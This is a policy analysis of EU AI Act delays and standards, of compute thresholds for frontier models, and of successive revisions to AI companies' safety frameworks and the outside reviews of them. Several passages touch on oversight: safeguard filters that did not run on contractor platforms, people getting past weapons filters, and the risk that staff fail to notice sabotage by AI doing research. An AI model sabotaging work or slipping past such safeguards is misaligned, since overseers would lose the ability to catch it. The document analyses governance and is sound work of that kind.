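
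In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) expressed concern about postponing the core provisions while AI was evolving so rapidly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, and to make other delays as short as possible. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that they also questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty.

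Legislators set fixed dates, which addressed the concern about certainty, but they chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. Under that proposal, the duties for listed uses would have started in July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed in January that the standards were ready. Under the final law, they start in December even if the standards are ready early. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, had asked for these dates.

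The amendment delayed the duties for listed uses by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027, by one year. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay did not cover most of the Act's separate transparency rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendment had entered into force only six days before that date, so companies that had prepared for the original deadline had already paid for much of the work.

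A later start also exempts more older products. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as the design stays the same. So a company that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without complying, while a competitor that launches an identical one in January 2028 would have to comply. The data protection authorities had opposed exempting existing systems since 2021.

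The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the design. Most AI companies update their products often, which limits the exemption's importance. The exemption also gives a company some reason to leave an old system alone rather than make it safer.

Companies would have to meet the duties on the fixed date in December 2027 even if the standards were not ready. In the recitals, legislators urged the Commission to have the necessary support in place "in due time", but if it did not, companies would face the same difficulty that led legislators to postpone the duties in 2026.

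### The standards available in late 2026

By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority. The total of 18 overstates the committee's progress, because only one finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was written specifically for the Act's high-risk duties. The major published documents include technical reports on data quality and environmental sustainability, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

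EN 18286 covers how a company governs the development of its AI systems, controls them throughout their life and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates the effect of one standard out of a planned set. A company that follows it can show more clearly that its management procedures comply with the Act, but still has no harmonised standard for showing that the system itself is accurate or secure.

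The timeline of EN 18286 suggests roughly when other standards might be ready. Its enquiry began around November 2025, and the Commission cited it almost a year later. The risk management standard went out for enquiry in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). At the same pace, the Commission would cite it in the spring of 2027, a little over six months before the first duties begin. A standard that entered enquiry after December 2026 would probably arrive too late. These estimates extrapolate from one standard, and standards on harder subjects may well take longer.

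The Commission's request for standards expires on 28 February 2027. Most of the standards were still in development in October 2026, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request again. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also requires it to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety law at the same time. These may eventually reduce duplication, but they add to the work of standards bodies that are already behind schedule.

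### Requirements that depend on the technology

The unfinished standards are only late so far. Once finished, some are much more likely than others to go out of date because their contents are tied more closely to the current state of AI.

| Requirement | What a provider must do | Dependence on current technology | European standard, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Run documented procedures and monitor products after sale | Low | Cited |
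| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Low | Draft |
| Record-keeping | Build in automatic logs of events | Low | Draft |
| Human oversight | Enable people to supervise the system | Moderate | Draft |
| Accuracy | Choose, measure and declare suitable levels | High for the measures, low for the duty to declare them | Draft for computer vision |
| Robustness | Make the system withstand errors and faults | High | No general standard among the listed major projects |
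| Cybersecurity | Protect the system against attack | High | Draft |

Record-keeping changes slowly because investigators will always want much the same information after an accident. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the Act requires logs of when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who checked the result. All of these records would still be useful if recognition systems became much better. An AI agent that takes thousands of actions an hour might need different logs, but a standard could add these without dropping the old ones.

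Risk management is durable for a similar reason. The Commission asked for a continuous process of looking for new risks, so if a more capable model creates a danger that nobody foresaw in 2026, a provider that follows the process properly should add it to its list. But procedures don't guarantee results, since a company can hold every required meeting and keep perfect logs while its system makes dangerous mistakes.

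Accuracy depends more on the technology, but the Commission avoided the worst problem by not setting a minimum score. It asked for standards under which a provider chooses suitable measures, tests the system against them and declares the results. The request defines "accuracy" as the system's ability to do the task it was designed for, so a recruitment system and a medical scanner will need different measures.

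Suppose a standard required software to find 90 per cent of the tumours in a fixed set of 5,000 scans. If most products found 97 per cent five years later, the standard would do little to protect patients. A duty to report the results would still help hospitals compare products. But eventually most products would score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them, as has already happened with many AI benchmarks.

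Robustness and cybersecurity are harder still to set standards for, because attackers adapt to defences. The Act names broad kinds of attack, including tampering with training data and designing inputs that cause mistakes, and these categories will probably remain useful for a long time. A standard that listed specific attacks to test would need frequent revision, but without such a list companies might be able to choose easy tests.

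The Commission tied the standards to the "state of the art", which it defined as established good practice at a given time. This does not require the latest research when it is still experimental. That is sensible for hospitals and employers, who should not have to rely on unproven safeguards, but it also means that a new standard already trails the best available methods when it appears. The gap hardly matters if safeguards improve slowly, but it could be dangerous where attacks improve quickly.

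A revised standard must also go through the same process again. Until the Commission cites the new version, a company gets the presumption of conformity by following the old one, so it has less legal reason to adopt the improvements. The long revision of the cement standard suggests that revising standards could eventually cause more trouble than first publishing them.

The first standard to appear was one of those that depend least on the technology. It may have come first partly because its drafters did not have to settle any technical disputes about AI models. But the standards on risk management and record-keeping should have had the same advantage, and JTC 21 had not finished either of them. The pace of change in AI alone therefore can't explain why the high-risk rules were late.

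### General-purpose models

The clearest case of technology overtaking the Act happened while legislators were still drafting it. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into risk levels based mainly on their use. For example, a system for marking exams could be high-risk, while a spam filter would not be. This works badly for a large language model, which can mark exams, filter spam and do many other things its developer never planned.

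OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council were still working on the text, and the European Parliamentary Research Service lists a new chapter on general-purpose models among the changes they made. If the Act had passed quickly in its original form, it would have had no rules designed for the models that most people now associate with AI. As with the B-52, a slow start left time to correct a serious omission before anyone was committed to it.

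The original proposal was probably incomplete even before ChatGPT made the omission obvious. GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose language model from OpenAI, had been available since 2020, so the Commission could have foreseen some of the difficulty.

Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models late but put it into effect before the high-risk rules. The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and its rules became enforceable a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The high-risk rules were in the Commission's original proposal and will start more than six and a half years after it.

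The new chapter does not depend on harmonised standards in the same way, though it does depend on a numerical threshold. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models and instead pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice.

### Why lawmakers chose training computation

Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. American lawmakers have preferred a threshold ten times as high.

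| Law | Training threshold | Other main test | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can also designate models below it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | The Secretary of Commerce |
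| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year for the fullest duties | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year | The state legislature |

Lawmakers liked training computation partly because the calculation is so simple. For an ordinary language model, training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text:

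- Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Training its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the European threshold but well below the American one. A regulator can check such a figure without running the model or agreeing on what counts as a dangerous ability.

Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. When lawmakers chose these numbers in 2023, models trained with more computation had been fairly reliably more capable. No test of dangerous abilities was as simple to define in law, and many of the tests that existed then would have become obsolete by now.

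The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computation to train. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law, with a test based on the developer's revenue. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The change probably made the law more durable. As computation gets cheaper, the cost of training a model of the same size can fall below a fixed threshold, but better chips do not reduce a large AI company's revenue. However, a revenue test would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

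### Cheaper training and more computation at run time

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023.

At that rate, the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP at the start would need only about 4.4 × 10²³ at the end. The plausible factor ranges from 6 to about 150. The measurements also concern how well models predict text, so they don't show how quickly the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability falls. But even the slowest rate would be a problem for a threshold that lawmakers meant to leave in place for several years.

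In December 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V3, a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The Act would presume that Meta's model had high-impact capabilities but would not presume this of V3, even though V3 did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

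Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when the model runs. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. A user can also run a model many times and keep the best result. This computation does not count towards a training threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would remain below the European threshold even if each answer used a thousand times the usual computation.

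This gap is smaller than it first appears. Extra computation at run time costs money for every answer, which limits how many people can use the model this way. If a developer trains another model on the resulting answers, the computation spent producing them counts toward that model's total under the recitals of the AI Act. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) as well as the original training run.

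Still, the largest training run no longer reliably produces the most capable model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier model that was weaker on most hard tasks. Both probably exceeded the European threshold, so the example doesn't reveal a gap in the law.

### How many models exceed each threshold

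When European legislators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, only a handful of models exceeded it, including OpenAI's GPT-4. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. It had found far fewer that may have exceeded the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, among them xAI's Grok 3. Both totals have almost certainly grown since, but outside counts are estimates because developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training.

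In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶. If they are right, the American threshold will soon cover more models than the European one did in mid-2025, and setting it ten times higher will have delayed that growth in coverage by only a few years.

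The number of models a law covers can grow without the law being flawed. If 200 models can help someone carry out a serious attack, the law should cover all 200. The growth is a problem when most of the covered models are ordinary products, because regulators then have less time for the few dangerous ones.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the technology. If a law covered every model whose training run was within a factor of ten of the largest so far, it would cover about 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady without legislators having to revise the number. But a model could drop below the threshold when somebody else trained a larger one, without becoming any less dangerous. A model that could help to design a biological weapon in 2026 would still be able to do so in 2028, when the law might no longer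 cover it.

### Changing the number

The EU gave the Commission a fairly strong power to keep the threshold current. The Commission can change the figure, and add benchmarks or other indicators, in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Parliament and the Council can block a change, but it doesn't require a new law. White & Case's summary of the 2026 amendment lists no change to the threshold, so legislators seem to have left the matter to the Commission.

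California's lawmakers kept more control. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, including that of a frontier model. These recommendations make the threshold harder to forget, but only the legislature can change it. New York's threshold is also written into its statute, so changing it would normally require new legislation.

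The US executive order of 2023 was, in principle, the easiest to update. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace its provisional figures and then revise the new ones regularly. The order was easy both to revise and to revoke because neither required legislation. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden had signed it and before the threshold had become obsolete.

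Even a strong power to revise a threshold may not solve the problem. The Commission could raise the European threshold to exclude ordinary models, but it would then miss more of the efficient ones. Lowering it would capture more efficient models, but also more ordinary ones. When training computation no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, no single threshold works well, and the Commission would have to rely on its power to add other indicators. Benchmarks are an obvious choice, but many would need replacing sooner than the threshold did.

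### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds have a good reply to much of this criticism. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. A first filter can be crude if a better assessment follows. Airport staff use metal detectors in this way, to decide which passengers to search.

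The European law largely follows this approach. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not pose the serious risks the law covers. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its abilities, number of users and other factors. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. DeepSeek's V3 could therefore have come under the stricter rules despite its low training computation.

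The reply works less well for California. Under SB 53 a model counts as a frontier model only if it exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and state officials have no comparable power to designate one that falls below. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill with the same threshold, in September 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. These requirements burden the developer of a harmless model less than SB 1047 would have, but missing a dangerous model is still a failure.

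Filters also make mistakes, and wrongly excluding a dangerous model is harder to correct than wrongly including a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold has every reason to complain, but the developer of a dangerous model that falls below it has no reason to come forward, and a regulator may not know that the model needs attention. Hooker goes further in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for current thresholds to reduce harm.

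Her objection is strongest against a threshold used alone. The European threshold can still give the Commission early notice of the riskiest new abilities while most of them appear first in models with very large training runs. As the methods spread and need less compute, other developers will reach the same abilities below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission will depend more on the scientific panel to notice them.

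## Safety frameworks that AI companies revise themselves

AI companies can rewrite their own safety rules much faster than legislators can amend a law. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The ninth version took effect in July 2026, and the last five versions all appeared within five months. In 1948 General Partridge feared that Boeing was shaping the requirements for the B-52. AI companies have more direct control because they write their own safety rules.

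### How a framework works

A safety framework describes a dangerous ability, a test for it and the safeguards required if a model has it. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Testers might compare the plans that novices write with and without the model. If the model helps a lot, Anthropic's safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model.

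Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the policy by releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. It did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous. This approach is sensible because an unclear test result leads to more protection.

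### Nine versions of one policy

The changes and reasons in the table come from the policy's changelog and from Anthropic's dated notes on each revision.

| Version and date | Main change | Anthropic's reason | Was a model near the old limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, and a pause if safeguards fall behind | First version | No earlier limit |
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Self-replication no longer triggers safeguards automatically; new AI research threshold; no fixed tests; testing every six months instead of three | Old trigger set too low; fixed methods go out of date | No, by Anthropic's account |
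| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | More thresholds, but no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels | Yes, Claude Opus 4 was less than eight weeks away |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks concerned | Yes, Claude Opus 4 was eight days away |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Public goals, risk reports and industry-wide recommendations in place of the pause commitment | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front | Yes, on AI research |
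| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | "Doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Yes, on AI research |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's trustees can request outside review of risk reports | None in the changelog | No limit changed |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Narrower threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Closer fit to the threat | Probably |
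| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI's help with research counts only if overall progress speeds up; fewer staff see full risk reports | The threshold should catch runaway self-improvement; some material is very sensitive | Yes, on AI research |

Six of the eight revisions came when a model was near or probably near a relevant limit. The timing looks suspicious, but people also tend to examine a rule's wording most closely when it is about to matter, so the timing alone can't show whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenience.

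### Corrections to tests and thresholds

Version 2.0 contains the clearest correction. Under the first version, a model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. The test, which a reader quotes in the Alignment Forum discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, was a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks. Anthropic later concluded that models at this level would not need those safeguards. It had set the threshold partly to have some limit in place while it worked out what the threats were. Under version 2.0, reaching the same level prompts more testing.

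Anthropic also had good reason to stop fixing its tests in advance. In 2024 it had replaced some placeholder tasks with ones it considered better, although the old policy may have required an amendment first. The first version of the policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in computation. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance, it found that its tests in one domain could not establish such a margin because nobody knew how to predict one reliably.

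The longer testing interval is harder to classify. Anthropic had missed its three-month deadline by three days and argued that frequent deadlines made its tests worse. That may well have been true in 2024, but at the recent rate of progress, the length of task a model can complete more than triples in six months.

Version 3.1 mostly clarified what the policy means by a doubling of AI progress. Progress has doubled when a year brings as much as two normal years would. If a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computation, a doubled year brings an 81-fold increase, because the gains multiply. The old text could also be read as referring to researchers' productivity, which could double without producing anything like an 81-fold increase.

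### Commitments that Anthropic loosened

The two revisions of spring 2025 reduced what Anthropic had to do shortly before ASL-3 first applied. The company had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March, so it no longer had to define the ASL-4 tests before it released Claude Opus 4.

In May the company removed two kinds of insider from the security standard. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This is a reasonable account of the risk, but the change also made an imminent deadline easier to meet, so the argument is less convincing than it would have been a year earlier.

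The most disputed change was dropping the pause commitment in version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures.

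Anthropic argued that the danger depends on every leading developer. If one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". It had also faced competitors when it made the original promise in 2023, so the change came from a new view of whether it should bind itself when others did not, rather than from a corrected test or a technical discovery.

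An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that many people had still understood the policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

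One critic of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The defence is correct about the text, but the critics have a good point about trust. When a company has used a promise to recruit staff and reassure the public, withdrawing it can still do harm, even if a clause allows it.

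Anthropic kept some conditional commitments to delay. It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will also delay to match them. Neither condition is likely to hold while several companies have similarly capable models and at least one has weak safeguards, which is when the original commitment would have mattered most.

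### The thresholds for weapons and AI research

The narrower weapons threshold in version 3.3 may be a correction, a loosening or both. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models might give relevant groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder for Anthropic to say that its models fell below the old one.

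The new wording has a plausible basis. Anthropic thinks the main obstacle to making a novel weapon is the need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists, so a model that saves a capable team some time may not increase the danger much. But a model could also increase the danger by giving modest help to many teams, even if each still needed a specialist. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

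He also expects that leading AI companies will change or get round a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases. But he would like them to honour thresholds even when a particular case seems not to count, because the point of agreeing on a response in advance is to avoid rationalising under pressure.

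Anthropic has revised the AI research threshold more than any other. Version 2.1 included a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.4 has no entry-level threshold. Instead, a model must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI must plausibly have caused progress to double. A model can therefore automate much more research before it reaches the threshold, although a separate section on misaligned models now covers some of the same risks.

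The July revision made the second condition harder to meet. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools kept it constant. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold would not apply because the overall pace had not increased. The change fits Anthropic's stated aim of detecting runaway self-improvement. However, AI would be doing much of the research in this example, so staff could still lose track of its work or fail to notice sabotage.

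On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and that the day before it had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The policy allows for expectations because test scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it is finished.

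Later that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its loosened policy probably didn't require this precaution. But a pause in releases doesn't prevent Anthropic from using a model internally, which is how AI speeds up the company's research.

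### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar mix of changes in April 2025, when it replaced the December 2023 trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying that its usage rules and other policies handled it better. No OpenAI model had reached the "high" level for persuasion, so the change did not release the company from any immediate obligation.

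OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to do this only after confirming that the risk had changed, acknowledging the decision publicly, and judging that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are more specific than a general right to revise, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

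Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that OpenAI had also reduced its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this out of its published list of changes. Such a list is much less useful if it omits changes that critics would object to.

Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction on persuasion in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. Within five months, two leading developers had looked at much the same technology and disagreed about whether persuasion belonged in their frameworks, so at least one of the revisions must reflect the company's judgment more than any clear finding about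 persuasive AI.

### What the EU code of practice requires

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter is for developers of models that pose systemic risk, which mostly means models above the AI Act's compute threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

Signatories must keep a safety framework current and assess it at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think that it is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. Signatories must also report on the risks of each model, and they generally have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

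The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Companies must give it an unredacted copy of the framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand further information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A year is a long time in AI, and Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. The duty to reassess sooner therefore matters more than the annual deadline, but it depends on the company admitting that its framework has become inadequate.

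Companies also set their own risk levels under the code and decide which risks are acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve a revision before it takes effect. It can object afterwards, and companies have more reason to listen to it than to outside critics because they might face a fine. The Commission has had these powers only since August, so it is too early to know whether it will use them against a company that weakens its framework.

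Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can also penalise a developer for not following its own framework. The threat of a penalty makes it riskier to break a precise promise, but it also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

### Whether outside review keeps revision honest

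Outside reviewers have already influenced Anthropic's risk reporting. In February 2026 the company argued that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect changes they had discussed.

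The August report shows why reviewers need to see private documents. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described an overall speedup above two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little given the uncertainty, but the public wording made the threshold seem further away than it was.

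METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by November. If informed people disagree this much about one threshold, a company has considerable freedom to choose the answer that suits it.

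METR published its August review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered and five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met. Outside reviews of a fast-moving technology can be late, just as technical standards can.

Anthropic also has some control over when it needs a reviewer. It requires a full outside review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the AI research threshold. By making that threshold harder to cross, Anthropic made compulsory review less likely. It has invited METR to review its reports anyway, but it could stop doing so without breaking the policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that helps choose the company's directors, can now request a review too, but had not done so by the August report.

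The terms of a review also matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. For the November reviews, METR had wider access and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

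Even a frank reviewer can miss problems that the company has not noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retrospectively raised its February estimate of the risk from very low to low. The safeguard was adequate as written, but a reader of the report alone would have had no reason to suspect that it was not running.

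Embedded evaluators might notice more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. He also wants legislation to include such evaluators. They could check whether safeguards are running and hear about a proposed change while staff are still debating it.

None of these reviewers can block a change to the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. An easier check would be for companies to report how their current models compare against both the old and the new wording whenever they change a threshold. Anthropic came close to this in August, when it disclosed that its models might give weapons-makers significant help but could not substitute for scarce experts.

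## Theories of when to fix a rule and when to leave it open

Lawmakers and AI companies have repeatedly had to rewrite rules they fixed too early. Whether they should have left more rules open depends on how soon anyone could have learned what those rules should be. Economists worked on this problem in the 1950s, when the American armed forces were ordering aircraft and missiles that nobody yet knew how to build. Lawyers have studied it in statutes and court decisions.

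### Loose choices in weapons development

The economists worked at RAND, an independent corporation since 1948. Many of their colleagues practised "systems analysis", which meant estimating the cost and performance of possible weapons and recommending the best one before anyone had built it. Their recommendations depended heavily on their assumptions. Lofgren (2017), in *A History of Thought in Defense Acquisition*, recounts that RAND's first such study, in 1949, found turboprop bombers more cost-effective than jets. LeMay disliked this result and changed the assumptions, which doubled the estimated cost of the turboprops and halved that of the jets. He was probably right to favour jets, but a calculation that can support either aircraft is a poor basis for a binding choice.

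The economist Armen Alchian proposed in 1952 that the Air Force treat developing weapons and buying them as separate decisions. He compared the developer to a chef, who prepares a menu, and the buyer to a diner, who chooses from it later. Buying and operating a weapon cost about twenty times as much as developing it. Developing two extra designs and discarding them would therefore cost about a tenth as much as buying and operating the weapon, so it would save money overall if having a choice cut that later cost by more than a tenth.

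Klein and Meckling (1958), in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions*, argued that a developer should begin with a course of action that could still lead to many different products and narrow the choice as the work proceeds, rather than choose among finished products at the start. Klein, Meckling and Mesthene (1958), in *Military Research and Development Policies*, examined the histories of most of the postwar American aircraft engines and many of the fighters and bombers. They advised the armed forces to define projects broadly, give project offices more authority to act on discoveries, and develop more than one solution to a hard problem. They also advised keeping early spending on any single design modest and starting tests as soon as possible.

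Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, explained the reasoning with two imaginary people, a producer and a developer, choosing an aircraft engine.

The producer first asks what the aircraft is for. A bomber carries so much fuel that fuel economy matters more than the weight of the engine, while in a fighter weight matters more. With existing technology, a more economical engine is a heavier one. The producer therefore orders the combination that suits the aircraft and is unhappy with any other.

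The developer wants an engine that beats existing ones on both fuel economy and weight. The balance between the two matters less, because a much better engine will be the best choice for either aircraft. Klein thought that a developer who insisted on one exact combination would get a smaller improvement for the same effort.

He admitted that he could not prove this last step to a sceptic, but his evidence that detailed plans fail is stronger. Of six fighters he examined, four ended up with different engines from those planned, five needed extensive changes to their airframes, and three had quite different military roles. In a wider group of 24 weapons projects, only three kept the engine they started with.

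The B-52 fits this pattern, since Boeing planned it around a Wright turboprop but built it with Pratt & Whitney's J57 turbojet. Klein described Pratt & Whitney's approach with the maxim "you never develop an engine with only one airplane in mind".

### How early people learn

Klein's advice depends on developers learning a lot before they spend most of the money. Suppose a weapon costs $100 million to develop. If $15 or $20 million of early work removes much of the uncertainty, the developer should start several designs and drop the worst. If the developer learns nothing useful until it has spent the whole $100 million, it may as well trust the first estimates.

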